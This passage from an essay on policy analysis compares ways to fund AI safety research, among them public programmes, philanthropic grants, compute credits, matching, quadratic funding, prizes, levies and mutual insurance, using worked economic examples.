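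The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made a larger bet on one idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. It aims to have AI agents model critical systems mathematically and prove that those systems are safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a "world model" that represents, say, a power grid, and a specification of what must not happen to it. An AI system then supplies a controller and a proof certificate, which is a proof that the controller meets the specification, written so that a computer can check it efficiently.

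If this works, operators could trust the controller without understanding the AI system that designed it, so the programme is a hedge in case interpretability research fails. But the proof is reliable only if the world model is accurate. By September 2026, some of the theoretical projects had closed, others were still active, and ARIA was accepting applications for cybersecurity work on a rolling basis.

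### One large philanthropic grant

In July 2026, Resolution, a new nonprofit, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Resolution plans to use AI systems to automate part of the theoretical work on alignment, alongside experiments, and will pass a small part of the money on to other researchers.

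The same sum would pay for about 265 grants of the Alignment Project's average size. One large team makes more sense if the work needs close collaboration and a lot of computing, as semi-automated research probably does, while many small grants are better when nobody knows which approach will work. The Alignment Project also compared hundreds of proposals, whereas Coefficient Giving made a quick judgement about one group.

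Tying part of the grant to hiring protects the donor from paying for staff who never arrive, but it also rewards Resolution for recruiting people who already do safety research elsewhere. Resolution says its pay is well above academic and nonprofit norms, so some of the grant may go to the higher salaries that Goolsbee warned about. A donor could reduce this problem by giving more weight to hires who are new to the field. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, so Resolution could lose its funding if Coefficient Giving changes its priorities.

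### Computing credits from a company

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. The research must be about the safety of open-weight models. The company suggests studying when narrow training causes emergent misalignment, or designing safeguards that still work after users modify a model.

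Thinking Machines publishes its own open-weight models, so it would benefit from both kinds of research, and so would its competitors. Credits cost a company little if it has spare computing capacity. But they can't be used to pay salaries, so they mainly help people who already have a job or a grant, and they favour experiments that the company's service can run. They work best as a supplement to grants.

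### Matching what developers spend

All of these programmes set their funding independently of what developers spend. A matching scheme instead adds public money to each private dollar spent. In the five-developer example, each developer gains 100 ln(G) million dollars from G million dollars of shared research. The developers together spend $100 million, but the best total for everyone is $1 billion.

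Suppose the government adds nine dollars to every dollar a developer spends on shared research. One private dollar then buys ten dollars of research, so it brings the developer 10 × 100/G, or 1,000/G. Developers keep paying as long as this is more than the dollar they spend, so total spending stops rising at G = 1,000. Developers pay 100 of this and the government pays 900.

With a match of m dollars per private dollar, developers spend 100 whatever m is, so the total is 100 × (1 + m). With a lump-sum grant, they cut their own spending as the grant grows. The table compares the two at the same public cost, in millions of dollars. The public benefit is still 500 ln(G), and the last two columns show its increase minus the public cost.

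| Public money | Total research, lump sum | Total research, matching | Public's net gain, lump sum | Public's net gain, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 150 | −50 | 153 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | −100 | 247 |
| 400 | 400 | 500 | 293 | 405 |
| 900 | 900 | 1,000 | 199 | 251 |

Matching matters most when the budget is small. A lump sum of 50 buys no additional research, while the same amount spent on matching raises the total by half. With a budget of 900, the extra 100 of research from matching is worth about 105 to developers and the public together, barely more than it costs. At that size, matching mainly gets developers to pay part of the cost.

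Real developers would have more ways to respond. If a company can relabel $10 million of product research as safety research, a nine-to-one match gives it $90 million. Anthropic currently counts work as capability research when it helps safety and capability equally, but such a match would give it a strong reason to count that work as safety research. The government can avoid this by matching only donations to independent researchers, because a company can't keep money it has given away.

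The right matching rate also depends on what developers gain privately. Suppose again that each dollar a developer spends brings it a private benefit of 50 cents. A nine-to-one match would then raise the total to 2,000. If the 50 cents come from attracting staff who would otherwise have joined a rival, the best total is still 1,000, which a four-to-one match would have reached. A government that doesn't know the private benefit should start with a low rate and cap the total.

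Matching also lets developers choose which topics are researched, so topics with no commercial value would stay neglected. A plain grant is better for those, since there is no private spending to crowd out.

Tax credits work much the same way. The Federation of American Scientists suggests them for AI companies that do interpretability research and for businesses that adopt interpretable systems. In the example, a 20% credit lowers the price of a dollar of research to 80 cents, so developers stop where 100/G = 0.8, for a total of 125. A total of 1,000 would take a 90% credit, equivalent to a nine-to-one match. Ordinary tax credits also pay for research that the company keeps secret.

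### Quadratic funding

A flat match treats $20 million from one developer the same as $4 million from each of five, although support from all five is better evidence that the research is useful to everyone. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a formula in 2018, called quadratic funding, that takes this into account. If contributors give c₁, c₂, … cₙ to a project, the project receives:

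(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The contributors pay their own part and a public fund pays the difference. Compare three projects that each attract $20 million from developers:

| Contributions (millions of dollars) | Calculation | Project receives | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from one developer | (√20)² | 20 | 0 |
| 10 from each of two | (√10 + √10)² | 40 | 20 |
| 4 from each of five | (5 × √4)² | 100 | 80 |

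A project that helps only one company gets no subsidy, while a project that helps all five gets four public dollars for each private dollar. The fund doesn't need to know in advance how many companies each project will help.

In the five-developer example, each developer would give 20. The total would be (5 × √20)² = 500, the best amount for the developers as a group. The formula also works when developers differ. If one gains 200 ln(G) and the others each gain 100 ln(G), the first developer pays for everything under ordinary free-riding. Under quadratic funding, it pays about 67 and each of the others pays about 17. The total is then 600, again the best amount for the group.

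The formula counts only contributors, so these totals leave out the public's interest. If five public bodies that each gained as much as a developer also contributed, there would be ten contributions of 10, for a total of (10 × √10)² = 1,000.

The formula's main weakness is that contributors can cheat. A developer that split its $20 million among five subsidiaries would collect $80 million in public money for a project that benefits nobody else. Because there are only a few large companies, a fund could check who owns each contributor, but it would have more trouble detecting an agreement among developers to support one another's favourite projects. The matches can also add up to more than the fund holds, in which case the fund has to scale them all down.

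Quadratic funding has paid for open-source software, which attracts many small donors. A frontier AI scheme would have a handful of large contributors who know one another well, so a trial with a limited budget would be sensible before anyone relied on the method.

### Prizes, promises to buy and procurement

The Federation of American Scientists also proposes several ways for the government to pay for results. In a prize competition, the sponsor announces a goal and a reward, teams choose their own methods, and judges pay whoever succeeds. The sponsor doesn't have to guess which approach will work, and it pays nothing if every team fails. But teams have to find money for the work in the meantime. If ten equally good teams compete for a guaranteed $10 million prize, each has an expected reward of $1 million, so a team that cares only about the money won't spend more than that.

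Safety researchers have used prizes on a small scale. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* lists a grant of $75,000 for a contest on how to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. A contest of that size can attract ideas but can't pay for experiments on large models.

A staged competition deals with teams' lack of money by paying them along the way. NSF has backed one for recovering valuable metals from waste. Eight of 130 teams won up to $2 million each for a ten-month first stage. Up to six will get as much as $2.5 million each for the second stage, and up to four as much as $3 million each for the third. The awards will cost at most $43 million in total, and the weaker projects end early. The organisers chose the winners seven weeks after the deadline and made the first $1 million available to each team a week later.

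An interpretability competition could follow the same pattern. The organisers could train hidden faults into several open-weight models and reward the teams that find the most faults with the fewest false alarms. They would need new models for each stage, because teams might tune their tools to known faults. Success would still be imperfect evidence that a team's tools can find faults that arise during ordinary training, because planted faults may be easier to find.

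In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to purchase a product that doesn't exist yet. Five governments and the Gates Foundation made such a promise, worth $1.5 billion, for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. An AI version could go as follows:

1. An agency publishes a test that an auditing tool must pass.
2. It promises to buy 100 audits at $500,000 each if a tool passes.
3. Companies raise money from investors on the strength of that promise.
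4. If a tool passes, the agency pays up to $50 million for the audits. If none does, it pays nothing.

Unlike a prize, this pays for use as well as invention. But vaccine makers had a clear target, whereas there is no accepted test of whether an auditing tool works. The seller would also have good reason to keep its method secret, so the contract should require the seller to publish it after a set period.

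The government can also act as an early customer. The UK has a £180 million scheme of this kind for British AI companies, though not for safety research. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the scheme's first two winners in December 2026. Companies in the scheme develop technology for a particular public need and keep the intellectual property. That may be good industrial policy, but a safety programme on the same terms would produce tools that other developers had to buy or reinvent.

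Procurement preferences affect which finished systems the government buys. The federation wants agencies to count poor understanding of a system as a cost. Suppose one company offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency adds $2 million to the first bid for the risk, the second bid wins and taxpayers pay $1 million more. Developers would then have a commercial reason to apply interpretability methods, but also a reason to keep their best methods from competitors.

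The agency has to be able to tell which system is more interpretable, and the federation admits that this is currently hard. If the score depended on the number of features a company had labelled, for example, companies would produce more labels, whether or not the labels were correct. A preference should wait until there is a test that developers can't pass so easily.

### Levies and mutual insurance

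With a levy, the government charges every developer, so none can free-ride. A public board then spends the money on research that everyone can use. If the five developers in the example each pay $200 million, they cover the entire cost of $1 billion. Each still gains about $491 million net, compared with about $441 million when they all decide for themselves what to spend.

They would do better still with a smaller levy, because 500 is the best total for them as a group. We should expect them to lobby for one. They would also want seats on the board, and a board they controlled would have little reason to fund research that mainly benefits the public or that might embarrass a member.

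A small levy would raise a lot compared with existing programmes. At 0.5% of revenue, Anthropic alone would have paid about $81 million in the first half of 2026, more than twice the Alignment Project's first round. Revenue is easy to measure, but a developer can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. A levy on computing power would apply to that developer, but it would also tax safety experiments unless the law exempted them, and an exemption would bring back the problem of relabelling.

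Mutual insurance is a way for developers to organise the research themselves. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, who share one another's losses. US nuclear operators have insured one another in this way since soon after Three Mile Island. Trout has suggested requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, with rules that encourage them to form a mutual. It would work roughly like this:

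1. Each developer pays a premium based on how risky its systems are.
2. The mutual inspects its members and records accidents and near misses.
3. It spends part of the premiums on research that could reduce claims.
4. Members that adopt the resulting methods pay less, and the mutual can refuse to cover a member that takes too many risks.

Suppose the industry's accidents are expected to cost insurers $500 million a year, and $50 million of research would reduce this by a fifth. A mutual insurer that covers the whole industry would save $100 million, so it would pay for the research, but an ordinary insurer with a fifth of the market would save only $20 million, so it wouldn't. The mutual solves the free-rider problem because it receives the savings from all its members' lower claims.

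The mutual also has a strong reason to get the least careful developer to adopt the methods, which no research grant can do. But it counts only the losses it might have to pay. If its policies cover at most $10 billion per accident, it gains no more by preventing a $2 trillion disaster than by preventing a $10 billion one. That would leave its research budget too small for the worst risks, and it might share the results only with members. Research on catastrophes would still need public money.

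Trout has also suggested combining a levy with quadratic funding. Developers would pay risk-based fees to the government, which would use the money to match their contributions to safety projects.

### Conditions that turn money into shared knowledge

A badly designed grant can pay for research that nobody else can use. The simplest safeguard is to require researchers to publish the paper, the code and any trained dictionaries, with a narrow exception for results that would clearly speed up dangerous capabilities. AI Forge's licence rule covers software. A funder should also ask for negative results, since researchers have little reason to write them up. It could hold back the last tenth of the money until all of this is available.

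Funders also need to avoid paying for work that would have happened anyway. When AISI launched a separate fund for AI security research in March 2025, DSIT (2025) said that priority would go to innovations that "would not be realised without this support". Applicants will usually say they need the money, so reviewers should also check whether companies already work on the topic. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* is useful here because it says OpenAI thinks outside researchers are most useful on conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans.

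OpenAI also says independent researchers often find it hard to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing. The Alignment Project can give its grantees cloud computing and credits for using companies' models. But these credits normally buy only a model's answers, not the internal activity that interpretability researchers need to record, so the most valuable thing a company can give these researchers may be access to its models' internals. A fund could ask each company that joins to let grantees run experiments on its models through a secure system like the National Deep Inference Fabric.

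Replication needs its own budget because researchers seldom get credit for repeating someone else's experiment. Yet repeated tests exposed some of the main weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. If the Alignment Project had set aside 5% of its £27 million, it could have paid for 27 replications at £50,000 each, the size of its smallest grants. AI agents may make replications cheaper.

Speed also matters, because a method may be out of date by the time a slow grant arrives. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, aims to at least halve its processing times by 2031, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*. The metals competition shows that public money can already move in about two months when the organisers plan for it. A fund could use a quick process for small grants and keep detailed review for large ones.

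The hardest condition to meet is independence from the companies. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects the Alignment Project selects. It provides a fifth of the total, so the fund wouldn't close if it left, whereas Resolution would lose all its funding if Coefficient Giving did. But people's roles overlap in such a small field. The Alignment Project's advisory board includes a scientist from Google DeepMind. It also includes Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. The reviewers may well have kept him out of that decision, but a fund should publish its rules for such cases.

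Philanthropy may become less independent as it grows. Resolution expects large new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Donors who hold shares in a developer lose money if research damages its reputation, and they can give less when its share price falls. Funds can reduce these risks by collecting several years' funding upfront, giving donors no vote on individual projects and guaranteeing researchers the right to publish without a donor's approval.

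Publicly funded researchers can depend on developers in a similar way, because they need access to the developers' models. AISI tells prospective staff that they will have priority access to leading models, but it relies on the developers to provide it. An institute that might lose this access has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. A legal right to examine frontier models would protect public researchers' independence better than a larger grant would.
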